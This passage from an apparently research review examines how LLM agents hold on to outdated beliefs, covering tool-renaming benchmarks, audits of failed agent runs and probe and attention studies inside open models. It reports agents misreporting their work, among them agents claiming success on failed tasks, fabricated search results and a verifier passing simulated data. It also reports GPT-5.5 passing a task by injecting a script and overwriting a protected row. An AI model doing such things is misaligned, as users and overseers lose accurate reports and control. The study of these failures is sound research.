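Five of the 15 models completed at least one of their 20 episodes with reshuffled names. The last column gives their stale calls when they could also keep a lasting record of what each name did.

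| Model | Episodes completed, fixed names | Episodes completed, reshuffled names | Stale calls per task | Stale calls with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55% | 25% | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% | 2.38 | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.33 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The other ten models averaged between 0.00 and 1.49 stale calls, but these low averages don't show that the models adapted well. When they failed, they usually ended the episode early, which left less time for stale calls. GPT-5.4 Mini made only 0.02 stale calls per task but completed none of the reshuffled episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them despite making over a hundred times as many stale calls.

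Memory reduced stale calls by about half for Qwen and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and slightly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Toh and colleagues suggest that a memory can preserve an old mapping if the agent doesn't update it well. But Sonnet 4.5 completed more reshuffled episodes with memory (60%) than without it (35%), so the extra stale calls did little harm. With 20 episodes per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

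### When a repeated call is exploration

Some stale calls are unavoidable in this benchmark, because the agent can't know that a tool has moved until it tries the old name. Each task needs four tools, and seven of the 28 move, so on average $4 \times 7/28 = 1$ of the needed tools has moved since the previous task. An agent that tried each old name once and then looked elsewhere would therefore make about one stale call per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash makes 0.93, which shows no sign of inertia, while Qwen makes 3.67, about 2.7 more than this baseline explains.

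Those further calls might also be deliberate. Suppose the tool under the name A moves to B, the one at B moves to C, and the one at C moves to A. An agent that wants the tool that used to be at A calls A and gets the one that used to be at C. Since that tool has left C, something else must be there now, so the agent calls C and finds the tool that used to be at B. It then calls B and finds the tool it wanted.

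Each of the three calls went to a name whose old meaning no longer held, so each would seem to count as stale. Yet the agent used every result to choose its next call. Toh and colleagues call this strategy cycle tracing, and they calculate its expected cost for a single reshuffle:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right) \times 6 \approx 0.708 \times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ extra calls.}$$

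The first factor is the chance that at least one of the four needed tools has moved. If one has, the agent needs up to six more calls to follow the cycle of seven names to the right one.

The agents did not consistently find this strategy. In completed episodes, reshuffling raised Claude Sonnet 5's average from 115.8 actions to 193.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 80.8 to 152.4, or about 18 or 19 extra actions for each of the four reshuffles. The comparison with 4.25 is a little unfair because that figure is for an agent that already knows what all 28 tools do, and the two models had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of them by the end of the first task.

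An agent that tries every tool name to find out what each one does now will call some old names along the way. This is inefficient exploration, not persistence. An agent is acting on a stale belief if it has seen that name A now runs a different tool and calls A again to get the original one. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look at the order of the calls and what the agent expected from each.

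### A group of tools that stops working

Ye's experiment adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent arranges meetings and has three groups of tools that all look up available times. Only one group works at any moment. A call to either of the others returns a failure that doesn't identify which group works now.

The main sessions last 90 turns, and which group works can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. At turn 40, Ye makes three copies of each session and continues them differently. In one, the first group starts working again. In another, a group that has never worked takes over. In the third, nothing changes. Because all three copies have the same history, the unchanged one shows how often the agent would have failed without a change.

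| Turns completed after turn 40 | No change | Return to the first group | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

All four models did worst when a new group of tools took over. Each stretch lasts 25 turns, so an agent that completed only 39% or 60% of those turns had many chances to learn from its failures. GPT-5.5 did better partly because it often called tools from several groups in the same turn. Some of those tools no longer worked, but usually at least one did. The extra calls waste time but don't make the task fail, so a tester who counted only calls to old tools would have judged GPT-5.5 too harshly.

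Trying a failed tool again can also be reasonable, because a bare failure doesn't reveal whether the fault is temporary. In a constructed example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the group has stopped working for good, and that working tools fail 5% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the group has stopped working is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29.$$

After two failures in a row it is 0.89, and after three it is above 0.99, so the agent has good reason to try the tool once more but little reason to try it ten more times.

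Ye also requires that the agent had settled on the group that worked just before the change. Only then does a return to that group count as perseveration, the psychologists' term for continuing with a response that no longer works. The condition is needed because in some sessions DeepSeek committed early to a group that happened to be wrong and stayed with it. Its success rate after the change was low in those sessions, but it had not learned which group worked before the change, so it had no such belief to give up.

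Two of the models could switch tool groups when instructed to. Ye added an instruction to reuse the most recently successful tool and to change groups after a failure. In stretches where the working group had changed, the share of turns with no call to the new one fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. With the same instruction, the share fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini and rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo.

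### Experienced agents and new ones

*Experience Rot* tests agents without the signal that a failed call gives. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests". The tool's definition lists "guests" when the agent receives its next request, but many agents write "attendees" again. The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants.

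The experiment uses a small calendar, task list and mail client, each with two versions that differ in one detail. Some agents start with the final task. Others first complete a similar task in the same conversation, on either the same version of the service or the other one. The agent does this earlier task itself, and the attempt counts only if the stored result is correct. The experiment covers six models and about 12,500 analyzed episodes.

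| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% to 100% | 100% | 26% to 49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The figures are success rates on the final task. With incomplete documentation, the agent can look up the range of a value but not its meaning, for example whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. In that case, experience helps while the service stays the same, but after a change, an agent with experience does worse than one without it.

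The 49% comes from the condition most like Leeds, in which the definition the agent sees lists the current field names or values, no error appears, and nothing marks the earlier usage as out of date. New agents almost always succeeded with the same definition, so it wasn't hard to understand. Where a definition showed the change, 69% of the experienced agents' first calls followed the old version. Some agents then read back the stored result and corrected it, so the failure rate was lower than 69%.

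A tool definition is not quite an observation, though, because the program sends it with every request. An agent that has already used a tool may pay little attention to its definition. A new tool output, such as a shipping record, might be harder to overlook.

Most of the evidence suggests that experienced agents don't check. They searched the documentation before the first call in at most 6% of their runs, while new agents searched it in every run where only the documentation listed the fields. Experienced agents also referred to the earlier task as often when it was out of date as when it was still valid, so they seem not to have noticed the difference.

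One run of GLM-5.3-Flash, however, was a clear case of persistence. The agent noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but kept it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The evidence doesn't support this reasoning, because the definition is more recent than the earlier success and the agent could have checked the documentation with one call.

Success after a change fell as agents gained experience with the interface, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. An agent should not ignore a current definition that contradicts its experience, even though ten uses of an interface give it better grounds than one use to think the interface is stable. Undetected mistakes are harmful here, and in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

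In a variation where the service returned the stored object after every write, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned object showed the wrong result and the agent didn't try again. These cases show agents failing to correct an error that a new tool output revealed, but they don't involve stale beliefs, because the belief that the write had worked was never true.

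The researchers also found that writing the early part of a run by hand can change how the agent behaves later. When they replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended in a check of the stored result, success after a change rose from 46% to 88% because the agents copied the check. With a hand-written history that had no check, success was 58%. A tester who writes the first seven steps of the Leeds run and includes an extra stock query could therefore teach the agent to check, when the test is meant to reveal whether it fails to do so on its own.

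The services are small and artificial, and none of the six models is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The models differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result and nearly always recovered, while three others never did so when the documentation was complete. As with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the insurance task, performance seems to depend largely on whether a model habitually checks its work.

### Useful information that agents ignore

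An agent can also fail to use new information when it has no earlier belief that conflicts with it. Engländer and colleagues placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to manage email, calendars and the like, the help text for one command included the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or examined it |
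|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, where the help text appeared in 97.5% of runs and the model called the command in 0.5%.

Models may have ignored some of the solutions on purpose, because a ready-made solution can look like cheating or a trap. The researchers counted an interaction when one of the agent's commands mentioned the solution, so the count doesn't distinguish agents that declined the solution from agents that overlooked it. However, when gpt-oss-120b had a larger reasoning budget, it interacted with the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 11%, which suggests that at least some of the neglect was oversight. A record of a stock transfer doesn't look like cheating, so the AppWorld rate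 is weak evidence of how often an agent would ignore one.

These results suggest that an agent in the Leeds test may ignore the log line because it makes little use of information it wasn't looking for, rather than because it resists giving up the figure of 42. *Experience Rot* guards against this explanation by including new agents, which received the same tool definition and used it correctly. But a new agent has to read the definition before it can write a call, whereas an experienced agent can copy an earlier call. Experience may therefore cause errors by removing the need to read the definition, without making the agent more reluctant to revise its beliefs.

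A tester could separate the two explanations for orders from Leeds by adding an arm in which the agent never reads the earlier stock figure of 42. In both arms, the instructions would name Leeds as the usual depot, and the shipping record would show that 35 units had moved to Hull and 7 remained. The earlier reading would be the cause if agents ordered from Leeds much more often with it than without it, but not if they did so equally often in both arms.

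## What audits of recorded agent runs show

In an audit, researchers read records of agent runs, usually failed ones, to find out what went wrong. Unlike in the experiments so far, nobody planted a change in these runs. Audits can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to set up, but they have no control arms, so an auditor has to infer from the text alone whether an agent was relying on an old belief.

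### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from November 2026, comes closest to an audit of stale beliefs. It uses two public collections of runs by teams of agents. The larger, Who&When, has 184 failed runs on question-answering tasks. Of these, 58 are from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs other agents, such as a web surfer and a coder. In the other 126, a manager assembles a team of experts. The second collection, MAD, supplied 19 runs, mostly of other systems.

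The researchers dropped seven very long runs and ran out of budget before finishing the rest. They completed 96, chosen in batches rather than at random, then excluded one whose final answer turned out to be correct. Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Each instance looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure and for anything that contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible.

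In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained such evidence.

| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| Acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| Acted on it | 7 |

The rows add up to 67 runs, which leaves one out. Perhaps no agent saw the evidence in that run, since the annotation scheme has a category for such cases. In one of the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

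No human annotators checked these labels. The Who&When runs have earlier human labels for the step that decided the failure, and Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. The two sets of labels use slightly different definitions, so some disagreement is expected.

In 55% of the Magentic-One runs in the sample, the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had produced, typically after the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. An auditor would be wrong to attribute such an answer to an agent's stale belief.

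### Contradicted or superseded

The 60 runs in which agents had the evidence and didn't act on it can't all be counted as stale-belief persistence, because some of the contradicted beliefs may never have been true. In an example the researchers take from another benchmark, an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and spends the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two observations show the mistake, but Alex never received the question, so the agent's belief was false from the start rather than out of date.

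The timing of the evidence helps a little in identifying stale beliefs. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present when the fault occurred. The Leeds run would belong to this group, because the reading of 42 was correct and nothing went wrong until after the log line appeared. However, a run in which an agent misjudged evidence it had from the start would also belong to this group, and the published counts don't separate the two kinds of run.

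In the other 36 runs, the fault came before the evidence. The mistaken belief could have been true once if the world had changed without the agent observing it, but more often it was probably wrong from the beginning. In 25 of the 95 runs, for example, the original fault was a fabrication, such as reporting the result of a search the agent had never run.

The tasks also gave beliefs little chance to go out of date. Agents answered questions and wrote programs in isolated environments, and no run changed a system shared with other people or programs. The audit is good evidence that agents neglect what they have read, but the persistence of stale beliefs may account for only a small part of that neglect.

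### What replanning left in place

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the previous one, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way. For example, a shipping agent whose order from Leeds failed might try again from Leeds with another carrier.

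In 35 runs, the researchers judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They didn't rerun any agents to test these judgments.

The audit found no successful responses, but the way it selects cases weakens this as evidence against the agents. It covers only failed runs and, within each, follows a fault that led to the failure. A run in which the agent dropped a mistaken belief in time and went on to succeed wouldn't be in the sample.

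In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) labelled every error in 50 failed runs, some of them also from Who&When. Besides the error that caused each failure, they found 331 others, and the agents had repaired 205 of these (62%).

### Why the shares differ between audits

Qi and colleagues also had people label the decisive error in 486 failed runs. In simulated customer service (τ²-bench), 46.3% of these errors conflicted with something earlier in the run, such as a tool output. In long coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro), the share was 24.1%. Most of the others conflicted with the task's instructions.

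Conflict with earlier information is a much broader category than stale-belief persistence. In one run, an airline agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations, although the fee had come up earlier and had not changed. The labels are also uncertain, since any two annotators agreed on the type of conflict in only 69% of the customer-service runs and 52% of the coding runs.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed runs by twelve models. In 21 of them, a check that the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent made no edit in response across all four of its submissions. In another 10, the agent acted on a wrong belief that the records contradicted.

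Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Failure as a Process*. They studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed and finalized them. In 4.1% of the decisive errors, or about 49, the agent continued despite evidence against its assumption. Another 30.7% came from assumptions the agent had never verified.

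That 4.1% and the 63% of runs (60 of 95) in the November audit measure different things. Zhao and colleagues assign each failure one cause, at the decisive error. If an agent makes an unverified assumption at step 3 and ignores contradicting evidence at step 10, they count the assumption. The November audit counts the ignored evidence, as long as it appears before the failure becomes visible. The 4.1% category is the closest match for the Leeds run, where the log line comes before the order, although that category too includes assumptions that were never true.

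### Failures without successes

Auditors can't determine how common persistence is from failed runs alone, even if they label every failure correctly, because an agent sometimes acts on a stale belief and still succeeds by luck. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs fail and that auditors find persistence in 60 of the failures. If it also occurs in 40 of the 800 successful runs, the overall rate is 10%, and persistence is six times as common in failures as in successes. If it occurs in 240 of the successful runs, the overall rate is 30%, and runs with persistence fail no more often than runs without it.

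Unusually, Zhao and colleagues had successful runs to compare with failed ones. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones, so their presence doesn't distinguish the two groups. But agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. They treat recovery as impossible from the point after which they saw no correct recovery, and half of the failed runs reached that point within one step of the decisive error. Agents in successful runs never reached it, so they had longer to respond. Easier tasks may also produce clearer error messages.

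### What the auditor knows and the agent doesn't

An auditor who knows that the order failed for lack of stock will search the log for a transfer. The agent came across the line recording it while looking for an address, so the evidence looks plainer to the auditor than it did to the agent.

The data from Qi and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. Three models tried to identify the decisive error under two conditions. In one, they had the recorded run and knew that it had failed. In the other, they also had the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as which software tests had failed. The table shows how often the models chose the same step as the human annotators.

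| Model | Customer service, run only | With failure details | Coding, run only | With failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |

The extra information helped every model on both kinds of task. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the annotators saw the models' better-informed answers before choosing their own. The annotators had the failure details too, so their labels also depend on hindsight.

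Zhao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could detect that a run was already beyond recovery after reading only the first part of it. When given the task's main requirements, the model detected 28.8% of such runs. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became irreversible. Deciding whether a whole run is lost is harder than noticing that one belief is out of date, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an agent should have seen what an auditor can see afterwards.

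### A new message in the chat

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes tasks closer to the Leeds case, because the requirements can change while the agent works. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 long tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. In 10 of them, the environment changes during the run, for example when a new email or chat message arrives. These changes are built into the tasks, but the researchers analyzed the failures by auditing recorded runs.

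In one task, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase-order form using a manager's rules from a team chat. While the agent is reading a colleague's request, a notification appears in the corner of the screen: "I need to walk back my earlier call on the Marketing camera." The message grants an exception to a rule the agent has already read. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. The agent then has to work out which entries are now wrong.

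The researchers describe the failure as "stale grounding", in which the agent treats messages as background noise instead of updating the state of the task. They add that once an early decision was part of the plan, the agent often didn't fully repair the plan in response to later evidence. This is consistent with persistence, but the case differs from Leeds in two ways. The first message openly withdraws an earlier decision, so the update is flagged. The second announces errors in the manager's own approvals, so it is partly a correction.

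It is also unclear how much the agents had read. Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3 both missed a late approval for one purchase. Notifications show only the beginning of a message, and agents must open the chat to read the rest, so the two models may have failed to look for the approval rather than ignored it. GPT-5.5 failed for an unrelated reason. It overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet.

The failure analysis gives no counts for stale grounding, and *LiveGeo* states that its case studies illustrate mechanisms rather than estimate how common they are. The scores in *OSWORLD 2.0* don't show how common stale grounding is either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed 3 of the 10 tasks with changes, a higher share than their 13% to 18% on the whole benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to conclude that changes do no harm, and GPT-5.5 passed one of them by injecting a script that played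 a browser game for it.

In a similar-looking task in the benchmark, an agent booking a hotel has to close a pop-up that moves around the screen. It takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but by then the pop-up has moved. The agent is relying on an outdated position, but it has no newer screenshot to contradict it. It might hit the button if it acted faster, but paying more attention to earlier observations wouldn't help.

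### Files that change while a coding agent works

Coding agents are the obvious place to look for stale beliefs in everyday use, because developers often edit the same files as the agent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. People checked 200 of these episodes and found that 93% were genuine.

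None of the audit's seven kinds of failure is specific to outdated observations. The closest is misdiagnosing the project, which includes misreading the code or the system's state and appears in 11.6% of episodes. Some agents did rely on outdated knowledge, for example when they refused to use a newly available model, but that knowledge came from training, not from an earlier observation in the session.

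The method would also miss many stale edits, because Tang and colleagues count only problems that developers raised in the conversation. If an agent overwrites a developer's newer work and the developer restores it without comment, the episode doesn't appear in the data.

Public first-hand accounts of deployed agents acting on superseded information seem to be scarce, but builders of coding agents do guard against this mistake. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a program that records when the agent last read each file. If the file has since changed, the program rejects the agent's edit and tells it to read the file again, which prevents it from silently overwriting the user's changes. The paper also describes accidental overwriting of whole files as "a common failure mode when agents reconstruct files from memory". This general remark, based on experience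 building such an agent, is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often the mistake causes harm.

The program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also blocks edits to a file that has changed since the agent read it. But it doesn't track changes made through the command line, so an agent could still overwrite newer work with a shell command.

Most edits that these programs reject wouldn't count as persistence because, as in Liu and colleagues' web-shop example, the agent hasn't seen the change. The agent learns from the rejection that the file has changed, and when it rereads the file, its context contains both the old version and the new one. If it then writes the old contents back without a good reason, it has persisted in a superseded belief. Companies that run coding agents could look for such cases in their logs by checking what each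 agent did after a rejected edit.

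## What measurements inside models show

An agent that reads the Leeds log line and still orders from Leeds may have lost the new information before choosing, or it may have kept the information but not used it. Both failures produce the same order, but they may need different remedies. Repeating the update should help if the model has lost it; otherwise, the model needs help choosing between the old value and the new one. Researchers can look for the difference in open models, because anyone can read and alter the numbers those models compute.

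### Probes, attention weights and replacements

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token the model reads. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from these numbers. Researchers collect hidden states from many texts for which they know the right answer, find the weighted sums that best predict it, and test those sums on other texts. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the hidden state, but the model may not use it.

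Attention weights set how much a token draws from each earlier token. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A large weight on an old value suggests that it influenced the answer, but other heads and layers may have mattered more.

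Replacing a component inside a model can test what caused its answer. Researchers run the model on two nearly identical prompts, one on which it fails and one on which it succeeds. They copy one component, such as an attention key, from the successful run into the failed run and measure how far the answer moves toward the correct one.

### Whether the current value is still there

Guo and colleagues applied a linear probe to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 1,200 dialogues where users change their preferences in music, meals or learning styles. The probe read the final layer just before the model answered and divided its probability among 21 possible values. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama. Probes fitted to shuffled labels assigned the current value 3.2% to 6.4%.

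A probe that uses only the set of values the user has chosen for the variable, not their order, is a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. The dialogues contain one, two, three, four or six old values equally often, so this baseline would give the current value a probability of about 29% on average. The actual probes did far better, so the hidden state must contain some information about which value is current. After adjusting for prompt length, the probes gave the current value a probability about 7 points lower when the models answered with an old value than when they answered correctly, so the current value was slightly harder to read in those cases.

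Many of these errors are open to dispute. Of Qwen's 589 old-value answers, 507 came from the half of the dialogues in which the user later remarks that they are "still thinking about" an old choice, the vague wording discussed earlier. In some of these dialogues, Qwen may have taken the remark as a change of mind. The probe would then show that the model tracked the last explicit update, but not that it failed to use that update.

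*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models that turn a user's requirements into database queries, and found less information inside them about which value is current. After a user changed a requirement, a probe could identify the old value where the user had first stated it (87% to 90% accuracy) and the new value where it was stated (89% to 94%), while guessing would give 50%. This is unsurprising because these models read from left to right, so later text can't alter the hidden states of earlier tokens. The stock reading of 42 would likewise remain in the hidden states after the log line.

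The harder test is whether the model has determined which value is current when it is about to act. On matched pairs of dialogues, a probe at that point chose correctly between the old and new values only 51% to 59% of the time. The information may still be present when a probe fails to find it, since three of the larger models chose the right value in 76% to 82% of the cases this probe got wrong.

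Dokme and Heck's result may differ from Guo and colleagues' because of what the model has been asked. Guo and colleagues' question names the variable, whereas Dokme and Heck's probe reads the model before it has written which requirement it will fill in. When Dokme and Heck supplied the requirement's name, a probe's accuracy at identifying its exact value rose from 18–31% to 62–94%, though that test covered requirements in general, not just changed ones. The same explanation fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models combine the changes to a box only after reading the question about it.

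A model may therefore work out a current value only when the value is needed. The shipping agent would do this when it considers the stock at Leeds, which could be long after it read the log line.

### What draws the model to an old value

Guo and colleagues measured attention at the point where the model answers, using the share

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}},$$

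where $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total attention on the old and current values. In Qwen, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher when it gave an old value than when it answered correctly (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0). In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.5 to 2.8). Llama makes the same kind of error without this clear difference, so the attention result doesn't explain old-value errors in general.

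Part of the 19.4-point Qwen figure may reflect the "still thinking about" remark, which was much more common in the dialogues Qwen got wrong. The researchers adjusted the figure for prompt length, but apparently not for the remark. In a separate comparison with prompts of equal length, conflicting updates shifted attention toward old values in all five models with reliable controls. This happened even when the models answered correctly, so more attention to old values doesn't always lead to an error.

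The replacement experiments give stronger causal evidence, and their prompts did not include the disputed remark. Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen had answered incorrectly after a variable's value was overwritten, and made versions that it answered correctly by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. They then measured how much of the difference in answer scores each replacement restored.

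| Part copied from the successful run | Average share of the difference restored |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |

A negative figure means the replacement moved the answer further toward an old value. The results suggest that Qwen's errors arise late and depend largely on how well the old values match the query. Strengthening the current value's key wouldn't necessarily reduce these errors.

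The researchers searched for individual attention heads that promote old values in Pythia-160M, a very small model with 144 heads. They used one set of examples to select heads that seemed to have this effect, then removed those heads while the model answered other examples. This corrected 38.4% of 73 old-value errors, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average. Most of the errors remained, so the selected heads are only part of the cause.

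One attention head attended little to the current value when the model answered with the old one, though the head could still have passed the current value on. Its attention to the current value averaged 0.57 on correct answers and 0.08 on these errors. A measure of how strongly the head would promote the current value if it attended to it was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.20 and 0.18.

But Pythia also lost some of the information. The probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 right after the update to 0.35 at the final question, where shuffled labels gave at most about 0.22. In 82 of 121 failures, the model favored the current value at first, then switched to the old one after reading more text. Copying the update's key from a successful run prevented 93% of errors when the question came immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned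 the old value again, came first.

Dokme and Heck saw a related change in their larger models. They blocked the model's access to either the old or the new mention and measured how much its preference between the two values shifted. At the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old one. A tester should therefore vary how much the agent reads between the log line and the order, because an agent that registers the transfer at step 7 might no longer use it by step 40.

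We don't know whether Pythia's gradual loss of an update also occurs in more capable models. Guo and colleagues tried the timing experiment on four larger models, but each gave an old value at most eight times, which was too few to analyze.

### How several old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of how a model can have the current value and still choose an old one. They imagine a model with a single attention layer that answers by copying one of the values it has read. The probability that it copies value $i$ equals the attention weight on that value:

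$$P(v_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the attention score of value $i$, and $T$ sets how much differences in score matter. In standard attention $T$ is 1.

Suppose there are $k$ old values, all with score $s$, and that the current value has score $s + \Delta$. The probability of choosing the current value is then

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{(s+\Delta)/T}}{e^{(s+\Delta)/T} + k e^{s/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

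If the scores are equal, $\Delta = 0$ and the probability is $1/(k+1)$. The scores then don't distinguish the latest value from the others, so the choice among them is random. The table shows how much a score advantage raises this probability.

| Old values | Equal scores | $\Delta/T = 2$ | $\Delta/T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| 9 | 10% | 45% | 86% |

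When $\Delta/T = 2$, the model is more than 7 times as likely to choose the current value as any single old value, but with nine old values it still chooses one of them more than half the time. To choose correctly 90% of the time with $k$ old values, the model needs $\Delta/T = \ln(9k)$, which is about 2.2 with one old value, 3.6 with four and 4.4 with nine. The necessary advantage grows slowly, but a model whose advantage stays fixed will fail more often with every update.

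The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $k$, and the middle of the curve is nearly straight. This resembles the decline that Wang and Sun measured with hundreds of overwritten values, although other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

Rotary encoding, the common method of encoding position, doesn't guarantee that the latest value gets a higher score than older ones, even though it is nearer to the question. The score depends on distance through a sum of waves, so it can rise as well as fall with distance. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 positions. If the current value is 1 position from the question and an old value is 5 positions away, the current value is favored by about 6 to 1. If both move 5 positions further away, the old value is favored by the same margin. Real heads combine many waves, and a model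 can learn other ways to track order, so the example shows only that rotary encoding isn't enough by itself.

Treating all old values as if they had equal scores is also a simplification. When the model made errors after four overwrites, the strongest old value in one Pythia head outscored the current value by an average of 0.26. If all four old values had scored that high, the current value would have received about 16% of the attention, but it received 40%. This suggests that the weaker old values had less effect than they would have had with equal scores.

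The account covers only values the model can copy. The Leeds log line doesn't contain the figure 7, so a model would have to calculate it from the transfer. Better attention to the log line might help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model does the subtraction.

### Redirecting attention or repeating the current value

If attention to old values causes errors, moving it to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding an amount $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value and subtracting it from those of the old values, in selected heads just before the answer. In the one-layer account, this raises $\Delta$ by $2\beta$. They compared this method, which they call routing, with a reminder that states the current value before the question.

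The table shows accuracy on about 960 preference dialogues that the researchers hadn't used to select heads or settings. They adjusted $\beta$ to each prompt for the first five models and used a fixed amount for the last two.

| Model | Unaided | Routing | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected by routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
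| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

The reminder worked better for the three Qwen models and Mistral, and routing worked better for the two Llama models and Gemma. Nobody has explained why. The Llama models still got about a third of the questions wrong when the right answer was stated just before the question, so repeating a fact doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

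Routing preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Redirecting attention to random positions changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and reversing the direction made every model worse. These controls are good evidence that a model's choice of value depends on attention to those words, even in Llama, where attention had barely differed between correct answers and errors.

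Neither method is a practical way to fix the Leeds agent. Both rely on a program that finds the current value using rules written for these dialogues, and that program could answer the question itself. Routing also requires access to the model's internal scores, which users of proprietary models don't have.

### Beliefs formed before the result arrives

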